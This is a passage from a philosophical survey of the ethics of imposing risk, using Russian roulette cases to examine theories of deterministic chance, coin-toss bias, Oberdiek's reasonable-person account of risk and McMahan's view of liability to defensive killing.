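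One could reply that the shooter's act began with the spin. Lewis notes that when people speak of a chance without giving a time, they usually mean the chance at the start of the period in question. That works for Live Round. But suppose the shooter finds a revolver on the table that somebody else loaded and spun an hour ago, and she pulls the trigger without looking. Her act begins after the cylinder has stopped, yet she hardly seems to treat her housemate any better than a shooter who spins the cylinder herself. To say that she exposed him to a chance of 1/6, we have to go back to before she touched the gun. We could also go back to the previous day, when nobody had loaded it and the chance was perhaps one in a million. So a defender of objective risk has to choose a time, much as Perry's opponents have to choose a reference class.

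Many ordinary risks resemble the gun on the table. When a driver speeds round a blind bend, either a child is already standing in the road or the road is clear. The contents of Jill's bottles are also already fixed. In such cases, the objective chance of harm may be close to 0 or 1 when the agent acts, even if the laws of physics leave much of the future open.

### Schaffer's case against deterministic chance

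If determinism is true, the chance that the gun fires is 0 or 1 even after the cylinder is spun. Lewis thought that a coin whose chance of landing heads is 0 or 1 can't also have a 50 per cent chance of landing heads. Schaffer (2007) defended this conclusion in *Deterministic Chance?*. He held that a number counts as a chance only if it has the six connections we expect of chances, which are to credence, possibility, time, the intrinsic features of a situation, laws and causation. He argued that a number between 0 and 1 in a deterministic world lacks some of these connections.

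Glynn (2010), in *Deterministic Chance*, identifies three that Schaffer thought it would break. For a spin that is going to end on an empty chamber, the objections are these:

1. The laws and the whole history of the world up to the spin are admissible evidence. Together they entail that the gun won't fire, so a reasonable person who knew them would have a credence of 0 in a shot. By the Principal Principle, the chance is 0.
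2. If an event has a chance above 0, it must be possible for it to happen given the same history and the same laws. In a deterministic world, that history and those laws rule out a shot.
3. Chances follow from laws together with history. Deterministic laws yield only 0 and 1.

Schaffer concluded that any other probability in a deterministic world is epistemic, meaning it reflects what people don't know. Those who disagree have to explain where the number 1/6 comes from and answer these objections.

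### Chances from the best summary of the world

Frigg and Hoefer (2010), in *Determinism and chance from a Humean perspective*, point out that the difficulty extends beyond coins and dice to classical statistical mechanics. The theory assumes that every molecule moves deterministically, yet it gives a probability that a gas confined to the left half of a container will spread through the whole of it. Physicists use such probabilities to predict and explain how gases behave, so it is awkward to treat the probabilities as merely expressing ignorance.

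The "Humean" answer begins with Lewis's later account of laws, from 1994. Lewis compares all the systems of general statements that could summarise the history of the world. Some are simpler than others, and some are more informative. A system that contains probabilities also fits the actual course of events better the more probable it makes that course. The best system has the best balance of simplicity, informativeness and fit. On this account, its general statements are the laws, and the probabilities those laws assign are the chances.

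Barry Loewer argued in 2001 that the best summary of a world with Newton's laws would contain probabilities. As Glynn explains, Loewer used three assumptions put together by the philosopher of physics David Albert: Newton's laws, a statement that the universe began in a highly ordered state, and a probability distribution spread evenly over all the exact microscopic forms that state could have taken. Statistical mechanics follows from them. They add little complexity, and we can infer a great deal from them about gases, melting ice and, presumably, spun revolvers.

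Schaffer answered that a better summary would add the exact starting position of every particle to Newton's laws, since every detail of history would then follow. Carl Hoefer had asked whether this would add infinite complexity or only one "proposition", and found no answer in Lewis. Glynn has a better reply. An unlimited mind could use the list of positions to work out what happened to each revolver, but the list doesn't state what happens in general when people spin revolvers. Lewis judges how informative a summary is by whether it states what will happen, or with what chance, in situations of a given kind.

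Hoefer also answered the objection about credence, by counting the full history and the laws, taken together, as inadmissible. Together they entail that the gun won't fire, so they bear on the outcome directly rather than through its chance. If he is right, the Principal Principle doesn't constrain what someone who knew all of it should believe. That removes the contradiction but requires giving up Lewis's view that such information is admissible. Meacham (2005), in *Three Proposals Regarding a Theory of Chance*, had already complained that philosophers disagree about what should count as admissible, and that Lewis's theory as it stands conflicts with statistical mechanics.

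Best-system chances have another odd feature that matters more for wrongs, which is that they depend on the whole history of the world, including its future. Lewis saw in 1980 that this creates a problem. The pattern of events that makes one theory of chance true has some chance of not occurring, in which case a different theory would have been true. Yet his principle implies that the true theory has no chance of being false. By 1994 he thought he could manage the problem by slightly adjusting what "chance" means, though *Raid Dissolving the Big Bad Bug* argues that no adjustment is needed. Even if the problem has a solution, the sleeper's one-in-six chance on this view consists partly in what happens to other revolvers, before and after his own night. It is no clearer why that should set back his interests than why a frequency should.

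### Chances at a higher level

Glynn defends deterministic chance by pointing to sciences other than physics. In one example, two pea plants each carry one gene for round peas and one for wrinkled, and one for yellow and one for green. Round and yellow are dominant. By Mendel's laws, their offspring has a 3/4 chance of round peas and a 1/4 chance of green ones, so it has a 3/16 chance of peas that are both round and green. Mendel's laws could hold in a deterministic world, where the exact positions of all the molecules already settle what the peas will look like. In that world, microscopic physics would give the same outcome a chance of 0 or 1.

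Glynn accepts both numbers. He proposes that chances depend on the level of description as well as the time. A walker's chance of reaching the centre of the labyrinth can be 42 per cent at 11:00 and 26 per cent at 11:30 without contradiction. In the same way, the chance of round, green peas is 3/16 at the level of genetics and 0 or 1 at the level of particles.

Glynn then restates each of Schaffer's connections so that it applies within a single level. A chance at the level of genetics should match reasonable credence given the history and the laws of genetics, without the laws that govern particles, and the event must be possible given that history and those laws of genetics. Schaffer would object that an event isn't really possible if the laws of physics exclude it. Glynn replies with a world in which physics is *almost* deterministic. Mendel's laws there give a plant a 13/16 chance of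 not having round, green peas, but at the level of particles, only an extremely unlikely quantum event could produce such a plant. On Schaffer's view, the chance can be 13/16 only because the quantum event is possible, and it would drop to 0 if physicists found that the event couldn't happen. Glynn finds this incredible, since the quantum event has nothing to do with why the figure is 13/16.

List and Pivato (2015), in *Emergent Chance*, thought that earlier defenders of these higher-level chances had not answered whether they are anything more than the credences of people who can't see molecules. They describe a system whose state at each moment is a number with many decimal places, and draw five of its histories, each of them deterministic. Then they round every state to the nearest whole number. The five rounded histories are identical up to the ninth moment and diverge after that. At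 the rounded level, the same past can lead to different futures, which is how List and Pivato define indeterminism.

List and Pivato count a probability as purely epistemic if it would become 0 or 1 for somebody who had complete information about the past. Halfway through a recording of an old football match, you may give your team a 2/3 probability of winning, but a complete history of football would include that result, though not the result of tomorrow's match. List and Pivato apply this test separately at each level, and they consider it a mistake to use particle-level information to judge a probability at a higher level. If we describe revolvers by their parts and by how people handle them, but not by the exact force of each push, complete information about the past leaves the result of a spin open, so the 1/6 probability is not purely epistemic at that level.

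List and Pivato's account can therefore allow the spin a chance of 1/6 in a deterministic world, but it doesn't do the same for the gun on the table. Anyone can see which chamber is under the hammer by opening the gun, so complete information at the level of revolvers includes that fact. By their own test, the 1/6 is purely epistemic once the cylinder stops. We could choose a still coarser level that leaves out the cylinder's position, but the only obvious reason to choose it is that the shooter hasn't looked.

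### Why nearly any spread of pushes gives the same answer

None of this explains why the number should be 1/6 for a revolver or 1/2 for a coin. The French mathematician Henri Poincaré developed the method of arbitrary functions, which does. Gallow illustrates it with a simplified roulette wheel that has 36 pockets, alternately black and red, each taking up 10 degrees. A fixed pointer starts at the edge of a black pocket, and friction slows the wheel at a constant rate.

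If the croupier starts the wheel at speed V and friction slows it at a rate δ, it turns through V²/2δ degrees before it stops. Suppose that δ is 50 degrees per second per second, so that the wheel turns through V²/100 degrees. A push of 600 degrees per second turns it through 3,600 degrees, exactly ten full turns. Slightly harder pushes give these results:

| Starting speed (degrees per second) | Total turn (degrees) | Colour |
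|---|---|---|
| 600.0 to 600.8 | 3,600 to 3,610 | black |
| 600.8 to 601.7 | 3,610 to 3,620 | red |
| 601.7 to 602.5 | 3,620 to 3,630 | black |
| 602.5 to 603.3 | 3,630 to 3,640 | red |

A change of about 0.14 per cent in the push is enough to change the colour. The speeds between 500 and 700 degrees per second divide into 120 narrow black bands and 120 red ones, and neighbouring bands are almost equally wide. If the croupier's pushes are spread evenly over this range, the probability of black is about 0.5004. If she favours hard pushes, with a probability density that rises steadily from zero at 500 to a maximum at 700, the probability of black is about 0.498. The distribution hardly matters as long as it is smooth, because any smooth distribution gives each black band nearly the same probability as the red band next to it.

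The same reasoning gives a probability close to 1/6 that a revolver's six-chamber cylinder, if it spins freely, will stop with the live round in line to fire. This weakens Perry's point about reference classes. Hard and gentle pushes will both produce shots about a sixth of the time, provided that even the gentle ones send the cylinder round several times. The frequency depends on the reference class only when the class fixes the push to within about one per cent.

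However, the method doesn't work for every spread. A croupier who could always start the wheel between 600.1 and 600.7 degrees per second would get black every time. Some mathematicians set such cases aside by asking what happens as the wheel's speed increases without limit. Gallow points out that a wheel approaching the speed of light would vaporise itself and the pointer in a thermonuclear reaction, so it isn't clear how the result applies to real wheels. The philosopher Michael Strevens instead requires a spread that is roughly even over small neighbouring ranges of speed, which rules out the croupier's.

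That still leaves open where the spread of push speeds comes from. If it is itself an objective chance, the method explains one chance by another, and Schaffer can say that in a deterministic world the only such chance puts probability 1 on the actual push. Strevens relies on how often people actually push at each speed, or would push. Others treat the spread as a law of nature. Gallow uses the credences that a reasonable person could have about the push before seeing it. Wayne Myrvold takes a similar approach in *Beyond Chance and Credence* (2021), where he calls the resulting probabilities "epistemic chances". Reasonable people may disagree about how hard the croupier will push, but given the mechanics of the wheel, their credences all lead to nearly the same probability of black. That probability depends partly on credence, because it starts from what people could reasonably believe. It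 also depends on physics, so if somebody secretly added friction to the black pockets, the probability of black would rise even though no one else knew.

A process can have more than one chance of this kind. Gallow describes a casino that picks six numbers at random and rolls a die to choose which of them to feed into a slot machine. The machine follows a fixed formula, and only one of the six numbers leads to a payout on the 300th pull. The chance of that payout is about 1/1000 if we calculate it from a smooth probability distribution over all the numbers the casino could have fed in, but 1/6 if we calculate it from the die roll. Gallow thinks that someone who knew all this should be 1/6 confident. Among 6,000 such machines, she should expect about 1,000 payouts on that pull rather than six.

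### Coins that land as they started

Researchers have measured a small physical effect of this kind in coins. The mathematician Joseph Keller showed in 1986 that a toss is fair if the coin spins perfectly around a horizontal axis through its centre. But people don't toss coins so neatly. In 2007, the statisticians Persi Diaconis and Susan Holmes and the mathematician Richard Montgomery analysed coins that wobble as they turn. They predicted that a coin will land with the same side up as at the start about 51 per cent of the time.

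The bias comes from the coin's wobble, which physicists call precession. An arrow sticking straight out of the side that starts on top would sweep round in a circle as the coin flies. Bayesian Spectacles' *Why a Flipped Coin Favors the Side It Started On* (2026) explains that more of this circle usually lies above the coin's centre than below it. The starting side therefore spends slightly more of the flight facing up.

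Su, in *Are Coins Fair?*, estimated that it would take about 250,000 flips to tell a 51 per cent chance from a 50 per cent one with any confidence. Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues (2023), in *Fair coins tend to land on the same side they started*, collected 350,757 flips, many of which they tossed themselves. The coins landed on the starting side 50.8 per cent of the time, with an uncertainty range of 50.6 to 50.9. That is roughly 2,800 more flips than an even split would give, whereas luck alone would rarely shift the total by more than about 600.

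The bias doesn't depend on anybody's knowledge, and coins presumably had it long before 2007. This supports the view that probabilities in such systems reflect something physical. But Diaconis and his colleagues also built a machine that tosses a coin so that it always lands on the side that faced up at the start. Gallow notes that a human toss could have exactly the same starting conditions as one of the machine's. The 50.8 per cent figure therefore describes how people toss coins, and someone who knew the starting conditions of a particular toss would not need it.

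### Which chance the sleeper could complain of

All these accounts give a number for a single act, which in the revolver case is the chance of an injury. In Live Round, the cylinder stops on an empty chamber.

| Account | Live Round, at the spin | Live Round, after the cylinder stops | Blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lewis or Schaffer, if determinism is true | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lewis, if spins are a matter of chance | 1/6 | 0 | 0 |
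| Best-system or higher-level chance, if we describe the gun's parts but not the exact push | 1/6 | 0 | 0 |
| Higher-level chance, if we describe only what the shooter has noticed | 1/6 | 1/6 | just under 1/6 |
| Method of arbitrary functions, starting from a spread of pushes | about 1/6 | about 1/6 from the push, 0 from the position | 0 |

Someone who thinks that the live round endangered the sleeper and the blank did not will want a level of description that includes the contents of the cartridge and leaves out the exact push, but needs a reason for choosing that level. As List and Pivato report, Frigg and Hoefer later argued that probability rules from mechanical engineering, genetics or meteorology are as eligible for the best system as rules about particles. This tolerance suits science, where a biologist and a physicist can each use the chances of their own field, but not a dispute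 between two people about how much danger one of them imposed on the other. If we describe only what the shooter has noticed, the chances equal her evidential probabilities, and objective chance no longer adds anything.

The method of arbitrary functions suggests a reason for the choice. The blank would have been harmless however hard she pushed, but an empty chamber stopped under the hammer only because of the exact force of the push, which no human hand could have controlled so precisely. We might therefore treat a fact as reducing the danger only if it would still have held under slightly different pushes. This gives 1/6 in Live Round and Thought Empty and 0 in Blank. It doesn't clearly settle the case of the gun on the table. A different push would have left the cylinder in a different position, but that position was already fixed, and easy to check, when the shooter picked up the gun.

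There is also the question of why the sleeper should care about a chance that fuller knowledge would replace. Glynn thinks it plausible that a person who knew all the laws and the whole history of a deterministic world should follow the microscopic chance and ignore the 3/16. Gallow's gambler likewise gives up 1/1000 for 1/6. The same reasoning explains why the sleeper would have had no reason to pay to stop the game if he had known that no shot would come. (Stefánsson, in *How a pure risk of harm can itself be a harm*, defines objective risk by what an ideally informed reasoner would believe, and accepts that it is zero if perfect prediction is possible.)

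The chance of 1/6 matters more to someone who makes rules for many people. If 600 people play the game on their housemates, about 100 housemates will be shot, and the mechanics of the cylinder, not anyone's credences, explain that number. This is an excellent reason to forbid the game, but it leaves open what each player did to a housemate who wasn't shot.

I think the most useful thing he could say is that 1/6 was not just the player's private estimate.

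Anyone with only ordinary human powers of measurement who knew how the player had loaded the gun should have reached about the same figure. That partly answers the worry about Handfield and Pisciotta's theory, which bases the sleeper's complaint on evidence only the shooter had. The complaint would still concern how the shooter treated him, since nobody has shown that a chance of this kind leaves a person worse off. It would also extend to Thought Empty, where the shooter had good reason to believe the gun was harmless.

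Few everyday harms have the regular structure of a roulette wheel. Gregg's survival, for example, may have depended on his genes in a way that no slight change in his circumstances would have altered. Gallow suggests that the chance may have no precise value when a process lacks the wheel's fine, regular bands. It may lie somewhere in a wide interval, but we could still say that it is above zero or that some event lowers it. On this view, Gregg's doctor may have reduced his chance of surviving even if that chance was never exactly 42 per cent.

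### What quantum physics adds

Lewis believed that ordinary coin tosses involve real chance. Air resistance depends partly on chemical bonds forming and breaking between the coin and the air, which he took to happen by chance. He was less sure that anyone could design a toss with exactly a 50 per cent chance of heads. Gallow thinks Diaconis's machine shows that quantum events don't disturb a coin nearly enough to give it a one-half chance of heads. They presumably disturb a revolver's heavier steel cylinder even less. If the push and the friction would bring an empty chamber under the hammer, quantum indeterminism might raise the chance of a shot from 0 to some astronomically small number, but not to 1/6.

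Chances that small are also everywhere, so they can't explain why Russian roulette is worse than cooking. If physics is indeterministic, the shooter in Blank may expose her housemate to such a chance too, and so may anyone who turns on a stove.

Radiation is a better candidate for objective chance. McCarthy's hospital visitor, Jones, was accidentally exposed to it, and a single decay can damage a cell that later becomes cancerous. On the standard interpretation of quantum mechanics, it was a matter of chance which atoms decayed while he was there, and this chance doesn't depend on a choice of level. But on Bohm's interpretation the decays are deterministic, so the scientists would have imposed an objective risk on Jones only if Bohm was wrong. It would be strange if Jones couldn't know whether he had a complaint until physicists agreed about quantum mechanics.

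Even a quantum chance lasts only until the atoms decay. Suppose the radiation has already damaged one of Jones's cells, and a year later a doctor carelessly throws away his scan without looking at it. By then it is already settled whether the scan shows a tumour, just as the position of the cylinder is settled in the gun on the table.

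## 2009 to 2017: Oberdiek and the reasonable person's estimate

A theory that makes the wrong of risking depend on evidence doesn't need to settle disputes about quantum mechanics, but it must specify whose evidence counts and how to describe a risky act that belongs to many reference classes. The legal philosopher John Oberdiek worked on both problems from 2009 to 2017 and answered them by appealing to the reasonable person of negligence law.

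Oberdiek began with pure risk. After *Towards a Right Against Risking* (2009), he asked in *The Moral Significance of Risking* (2012) what a drunk driver who gets home safely has done to someone the driver nearly hit. According to a review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, Oberdiek thought that person could truthfully tell the driver "your act wronged me", even without any injury or distress. He argued that the driving had narrowed that person's range of safe options. He claimed only that imposing a risk is prima facie wrong, meaning wrong unless something justifies it, and accepted that the law might have reason to ignore some of these wrongs.

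Oberdiek (2017), in *Imposing Risk*, built a general theory on these ideas. He observes that people create most of the risks of modern life, by driving, making chemicals and putting up buildings, and so are morally responsible for them. Kenneth Simons, a legal scholar who reviewed the book for Jotwell in 2018, explains that Oberdiek treats rights as the conclusions of moral arguments rather than their premises. On this view, we must work out which risks people may impose on each other before we can know what rights they have. McCarthy held that even a justified risk infringes a right, but Oberdiek rejects the distinction between infringing and violating a right, and defends a right against *impermissible* risks only. Whether someone's right has been violated therefore depends on how large the risk was, and that can depend on how we describe the act.

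### Practical and normative

Oberdiek wants a conception of risk that is practical, so that people can use it when they decide what to do, and normative, so that we have grounds to criticise their estimates. Simons quotes him as saying that purely subjective accounts, on which the risk is whatever the agent believes it to be, are "suitably practical but insufficiently normative". The shooter who feels lucky can use her own estimate of one in a hundred, but if her estimate *is* the risk, nobody can fault her for ignoring what she knew about the gun.

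Requiring her beliefs to be consistent doesn't help much. If she puts the probability of a shot at 1 per cent and of no shot at 99 per cent, her credences obey the rules of probability. Placani and Broadhead (2024), in *Risk and Responsibility in Context*, cite Oberdiek for the point that an extreme version of this view yields as many estimates of a risk as there are beliefs about it, and may leave no way to prefer one to another. We could also require people to fit their credences to their evidence, but each person would still have to judge how strongly the evidence supports a belief.

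Relative frequency has the opposite problem. It shows that the lucky shooter is mistaken, because about a sixth of such revolvers fire however lucky she feels, but it is hard to use. This is largely because of the reference class problem, which Simons compares with a puzzle familiar to tort lawyers. A subway employee pushes a passenger onto a train, and somebody standing far away is injured. The injury was extremely improbable under that description, but easy to foresee under an equally true one that mentions the dynamite the passenger was carrying.

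In the abstract of the book's second chapter, Oberdiek proposes to combine the strengths of the subjective and objective accounts. He uses the estimate that a reasonable person would make from a particular body of evidence. Rowe notes that this person may base the estimate on objective probabilities where they are available. This makes risk an evidential probability. A frequency matters only as part of the evidence, so the one-in-a-million figure for dog walks counts only if a reasonable dog owner would have it.

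The combined account doesn't yet settle how to describe the act. The subway employee and the injured bystander could agree on every statistic and still disagree about whether the risk was that of pushing a passenger or of pushing a passenger carrying explosives.

### Descriptions that both sides can accept

Oberdiek turns to contractualism, a moral theory under which people may act only on principles that nobody could reasonably reject. On his version, a risk is permissible if no individual could reasonably reject the principle that allows it, considering what she herself stands to gain and lose. He applies the same idea to how risks are described, arguing that we have a moral duty to describe the risks we impose in a way that we could justify to each other. He calls this "epistemic contractualism", and Simons quotes his claim that morality itself "places normative pressure on our factual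 beliefs".

Suppose a district has 50,000 residents, 1,000 of them work in its coal mine, and accidents there kill one miner a year on average. The miners bear all of this risk, and their probability of dying in the mine each year is one in 1,000. The owner could still truthfully say that the average resident's probability is one in 50,000. In a similar example, Oberdiek holds that proper respect for coal miners in West Virginia requires us to consider the risks they face in the mines, not the lower risks that anyone living in coal country faces.

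This procedure can look circular, because the strength of a miner's objection seems to depend on the size of the risk, but the size of the risk depends on which description survives people's objections. Oberdiek can answer this worry. Before anyone has agreed on the right figure, the miner can object that the lower one leaves out something he and the owner both know, that he works underground.

The owner, too, could reasonably reject a description that required her to know things she had no way of finding out. Oberdiek therefore looks for a standpoint that protects potential victims without asking too much of the people who impose risks on them, and he thinks the reasonable person's standpoint does this.

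Contractualists don't have to agree with Oberdiek that risk depends on evidence. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* argues that we should discount people's complaints by the objective risk they face, not the epistemic one. In Blank, the objective chance of injury was 0, which would reduce the sleeper's complaint to nothing. On Oberdiek's view, the risk was just under one in six. So the requirement to justify ourselves to each person doesn't tell us which kind of probability to use. Oberdiek chooses evidence because he thinks moral norms must guide action, and he criticises Thomson for making duty depend on facts that are discovered only afterwards.

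### The duty to investigate

Someone who must act on her evidence has a reason not to collect evidence that might count against what she wants to do. To prevent this, Oberdiek adds a duty to take reasonable care to investigate the relevant causal facts before acting. How much investigation the duty requires depends on people's limited ability to find things out.

In a case from Simons, a man digs a ditch that encircles another person, without knowing that anyone is there. The person has an 80 per cent chance of falling in and getting stuck, and a reasonable investigation would have revealed his presence. (Simons uses the case to make a different point, about traps.) Suppose the digger's evidence made it 1 per cent likely that somebody was inside the circle. The probability of trapping someone was then 0.01 × 0.8, or 0.8 per cent, on the evidence he had, but 80 per cent on the evidence he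 should have had.

We can criticise the digger without using the higher figure. He could have looked round with almost no effort, and even on his own evidence there was a 0.8 per cent probability that doing so would prevent an accident. Both figures therefore support the conclusion that he acted wrongly, but the higher one makes the risk he imposed 100 times as large.

Now suppose that nobody was inside the circle. The digger would have seen this if he had looked round, so on the evidence he should have had, the probability of trapping someone was 0. The same is true of Prichard's driver if she races out of the side road when the main road is empty, because she would have seen that it was empty if she had slowed down. It would be strange if the duty to investigate excused the people who break it. Oberdiek could say that the driver's failure to look was itself the wrong, and measure her risk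 on the evidence she had at the time. But if we treat Simons's digger the same way, his risk goes back down to 0.8 per cent. Using the higher figure in each case would give plausible verdicts, but no single reasonable person would have made both estimates.

It's also unclear how closely Oberdiek's reasonable person resembles the one in tort law. He writes in a footnote that he does not fully endorse the legal version, and Simons complains that he never explains the difference. This matters when we ask how much a person should have found out. The judges in *Roe* could rely on what competent anaesthetists knew in 1947, but no profession has established how carefully someone should look round before digging a ditch.

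### One walk, several probabilities

Even someone who has investigated properly may have several ways to describe what she is doing. Oberdiek holds that "risks must be given their gravest characterization". As Rowe explains, requiring a description that is justifiable to both the victim and the agent stops people from playing down the risks they impose.

Suppose the statistics in Burri's dog walker example also cover three narrower groups of walks, some of which overlap.

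| Description of the walk | Hours a year | Serious accidents | Accidents per million hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking a dog | 365 million | 365 | 1 |
| Walking a dog that has had obedience training | 100 million | 50 | 0.5 |
| Walking a dog near a school | 15 million | 45 | 3 |
| Walking a Pit Bull | 20 million | 80 | 4 |

An owner walks her trained Pit Bull near a school for an hour. All four descriptions in the table are true of her walk, and the highest probability is eight times the lowest. If she thinks of herself as walking a trained dog, she will put the probability of a serious accident at one in two million. If Oberdiek's rule requires the highest figure in the table, she has to think of herself as walking a Pit Bull and justify a probability of four in a million.

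But she also knows that she is near a school and that her dog has had training. Nobody has figures for trained Pit Bulls near schools. If each factor multiplies the average rate independently, her best estimate is 1 × 0.5 × 3 × 4, or six in a million. She could also count only the factors that raise the risk, which gives 1 × 3 × 4, or 12 in a million. "Gravest" could therefore mean 4, 6 or 12 in a million.

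Epistemic contractualism seems to favour 6. A passer-by could reasonably reject a description that left out the breed or the school, and the owner could reject one that left out the training. But a statistician would also arrive at 6 by using all the evidence, without considering what anyone could justify to anyone else. The rule changes the estimate only where evidence is lacking. If nobody knows whether training makes Pit Bulls any safer, it could require the owner to assume that it doesn't and use 12. That may be fair to the passer-by, but 12 then reflects both the evidence and a decision about who should bear the uncertainty.

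Burri draws a more radical conclusion from cases like this. She argues that a conscientious person will usually recognise that features of her situation may affect the risk in ways she can't quantify, so she can't in good faith put a number on the risk of walking her own dog. Burri therefore thinks that principles about permissible risk should not refer to the size of an individual agent's risk. The owner can still use the figures in the table, but only as figures for broad groups of walks.

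### Simons's objections

Simons agrees that the reasonable person is a persuasive middle way between the facts and the agent's beliefs. But he finds it unclear what the gravest characterization means. If the mine owner may not use the figure for the whole district, should she use the higher risk that inattentive miners face? What about miners who are already ill, or who choose not to use safety equipment?

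Suppose the mine kills one of its 1,000 miners a year on average, and 100 inattentive miners suffer half the deaths. Their risk is then 0.5/100, or one in 200 a year, while everyone else's is 0.5/900, or one in 1,800. If the owner applied the higher figure to every miner, she would expect five deaths a year instead of one. She could also keep choosing narrower groups. If determinism is true, she would eventually reach a group whose members are all certain to die, as Perry argued.

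Oberdiek could reply that the owner need only use what a reasonable person in her position would know. If she can't tell which miners are inattentive, her estimate for each miner is one in 1,000. But this doesn't answer all of Simons's questions. A medical examination might reveal which miners are ill, so the duty to investigate may require her to offer one and use the higher figure for those who are ill. She may also already know which miners refuse to wear a helmet. If those miners have a weaker complaint, that is because they could easily protect themselves, not because they are in less danger. It seems better to say so than to describe them in a way that makes their risk look smaller.

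Simons also doubts that we can neatly separate the people who impose risks from the people who suffer them, since most of us do both whenever we travel. He finds Oberdiek's demand for grave descriptions more convincing for pedestrians who never drive, because they are more vulnerable than drivers. But if nearly everyone both drives and walks, a high estimate restricts the same people it protects, and may lead us to forbid something that benefits them all. Simons thinks such cases require principles about the fair distribution of risks and benefits, which he says Oberdiek largely neglects.

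Oberdiek tries to show that his theory wouldn't forbid too much. He says that when we judge a risky activity, we should consider what would follow for "any activity with the same risk profile". Amish farmers may reject modern transport, but they too benefit from being allowed to impose risks, so they probably could not reasonably reject a principle that allows activities with similar risks and benefits. Simons finds this argument promising, but worries that it adds together different people's benefits, which Oberdiek criticises elsewhere. The argument also relies on the disputed descriptions, because whether two activities have the same risk profile depends on how we describe them.

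Simons's other objection is that even if moral norms guide action, people may still be strictly responsible for harm, meaning responsible without being at fault. A norm can require someone to pay compensation even if she should have acted exactly as she did. Tort law contains such norms for abnormally dangerous activities, animals and manufacturing defects. Thomson's stove owner might therefore have been right to turn on her stove and still owe her neighbour's family compensation. Oberdiek can accept this without changing his account of permissible risk, since the evidence beforehand could determine what people may do while the outcome helps determine what they owe afterwards.

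### Whose evidence?

Calling a wrong "evidence-relative" doesn't settle whose evidence we should use. The relevant evidence could be what the agent has, what she could reasonably have obtained, what the victim has, or the best that anyone has, and all four can differ in a single case.

A manager sends a miner underground for a shift. She has looked only at the accident records, which put his probability of dying at one in 100,000. An unopened report on her desk contains that morning's gas reading, which would raise her estimate to one in 1,000. The miner hasn't seen the reading either, but he has a lung condition he has told nobody about, and on his evidence the probability is one in 20,000. A geologist abroad has seen all the company's data and has just discovered that the tunnel roof is about to give way. She hasn't yet told anyone, and on her evidence the probability is one in ten.

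Under Oberdiek's standard, the probability that counts is one in 1,000. The manager can't reduce the risk she imposes by leaving the report unopened, but she doesn't have to know what the geologist hasn't told anyone. The judges in *Roe* took a similar view when they excused the anaesthetist for not knowing about deep dye.

The miner's evidence is harder to deal with, because he knows something important about how dangerous the shift is for him that the manager can learn only if he tells her. If she asks about his health and he lies, she has done what a reasonable person would do, and the lower probability still seems the right one for judging her. If she never asks, his condition may be part of what she could reasonably have found out. The victim's evidence is even less useful as a standard in cases of pure risk, because the victim, like the sleeper in Live Round, doesn't know about the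 risk.

If the best evidence anyone has determines the size of the risk, the risk can depend on people who have nothing to do with the act. In Predictor, the onlooker's knowledge would reduce the sleeper's risk to zero. If the onlooker had stayed at home and no one else could predict the result, the same shot would have imposed a risk of one in six.

Predictor is also a problem for Oberdiek's standard if the onlooker is sitting in the room and would answer honestly. The shooter could then have asked and learned that the gun wouldn't fire, so the risk was 0 on the evidence she could reasonably have obtained. Yet she seems to treat her housemate just as badly as she would if nobody knew the answer. The empty road raised the same problem. We expect people to investigate so that they will hold back if they find danger, but they might have found none.

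### Placani's hybrid

*When the Risk of Harm Harms* (Placani 2017) combines objective and subjective elements differently from Oberdiek, who lets moral considerations influence which description we use to estimate a probability. Placani bases the likelihood of harm on frequencies and uses judgement to decide whether an increase in it is large enough to matter. She defines risking harm as increasing the likelihood of harm "in a non-trivial sense". Whether an increase is trivial depends on the probability and severity of the harm, and on a judgement about the importance of the results.

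On this view, two people can agree about the frequencies and disagree about whether an act is risky. Placani notes that a community that loves risk might tolerate what a more cautious one would call too risky, and that some communities might not regard a given act as risky at all. She puts these complications aside, but they matter if a wrong depends on there being a risk. Suppose a factory's fumes raise each neighbour's probability of death by one in 100,000 a year. Neighbours who had learned to think little of the fumes might have no complaint, even though people breathing the same fumes elsewhere would.

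Placani considers only risks that someone imposes intentionally, without consent and in order to cause harm. She argues that these can wrong the victim and can also harm him, by denying his moral worth and so setting back his interest in dignity. In one of her examples, Martin puts obstacles on the course of a drag race to make it more exciting. He intends to make the race more dangerous, but he would be devastated if anyone got hurt, so her argument doesn't cover him. A shooter who plays Russian roulette for the thrill and hopes that the gun won't fire resembles Martin, so the argument applies to Live Round only if the shooter wants to hit her housemate.

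Blank remains difficult even if the shooter does want to hit him, because Placani assumes that the agent must succeed in creating a risk. The shooter creates no risk if we compare her gun with others that hold such blanks, but she does create one if we compare it with others that hold what looks like a live round. We can't choose between these groups by judging how serious a risk is. Oberdiek's standard lets us choose, because it relies on what the shooter reasonably took the cartridge to be, though Rowe later objected that a credence can't set back anybody's interests.

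## 2005 to 2022: cases where agent and victim hold different evidence

The sleeper in the revolver cases has no evidence about the gun and can't protect himself. But many people in danger know they are and can fight back, sometimes against somebody who has no idea that he is dangerous. The same injury may then be much more probable on one person's evidence than on the other's, and rights theorists have to say which of them may use force. Contractualists face a similar difficulty when they weigh people's complaints about a risky policy, because the strength of a complaint depends on whose probability they use.

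### A car out of control

*The Basis of Moral Liability to Defensive Killing* (McMahan 2005) describes a driver who keeps his car in good repair and always drives carefully. A freak event sends the car towards a pedestrian, who will die unless she blows it up with the driver inside. Suppose that one careful trip in 100 million kills a pedestrian. The probability of a pedestrian's death was then 1 in 100 million on the driver's evidence when he set out, but it is close to 1 on the pedestrian's evidence once the car has swerved.

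McMahan thinks that the pedestrian may kill the driver because he is *liable* to defensive killing, meaning that killing him would neither wrong him nor violate his rights. The driver has done nothing blameworthy, but he chose to drive for his own purposes, knowing that this carried a tiny risk to other people. The pedestrian could also have avoided the accident by staying at home, and McMahan admits that the moral difference between the two is slight. Since only one of them can survive, he thinks it fair that the person who imposed the risk should bear the harm. If she could save herself by accepting a minor injury and injuring the driver in turn, she might have to do that instead.

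On his general account, a person is liable if they are morally responsible for a threat of unjust harm through an act that lacks objective justification, meaning justification in light of all the facts. A harm is unjust if the victim is not liable to it and hasn't consented to it. The driver's trip was reasonable, but it lacked objective justification because his car was going to go out of control. Moore would have judged the trip the same way.

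But while the facts determine whether a threat is unjust, they don't alone make someone liable for it, because responsibility depends on what the person could have foreseen. In another of McMahan's cases, a villain ties you to a bomb and secretly wires it to a stranger's phone. The stranger is about to press "send", which will kill you. He is no more liable than a man who was pushed off a cliff above you, because he can't foresee the danger.

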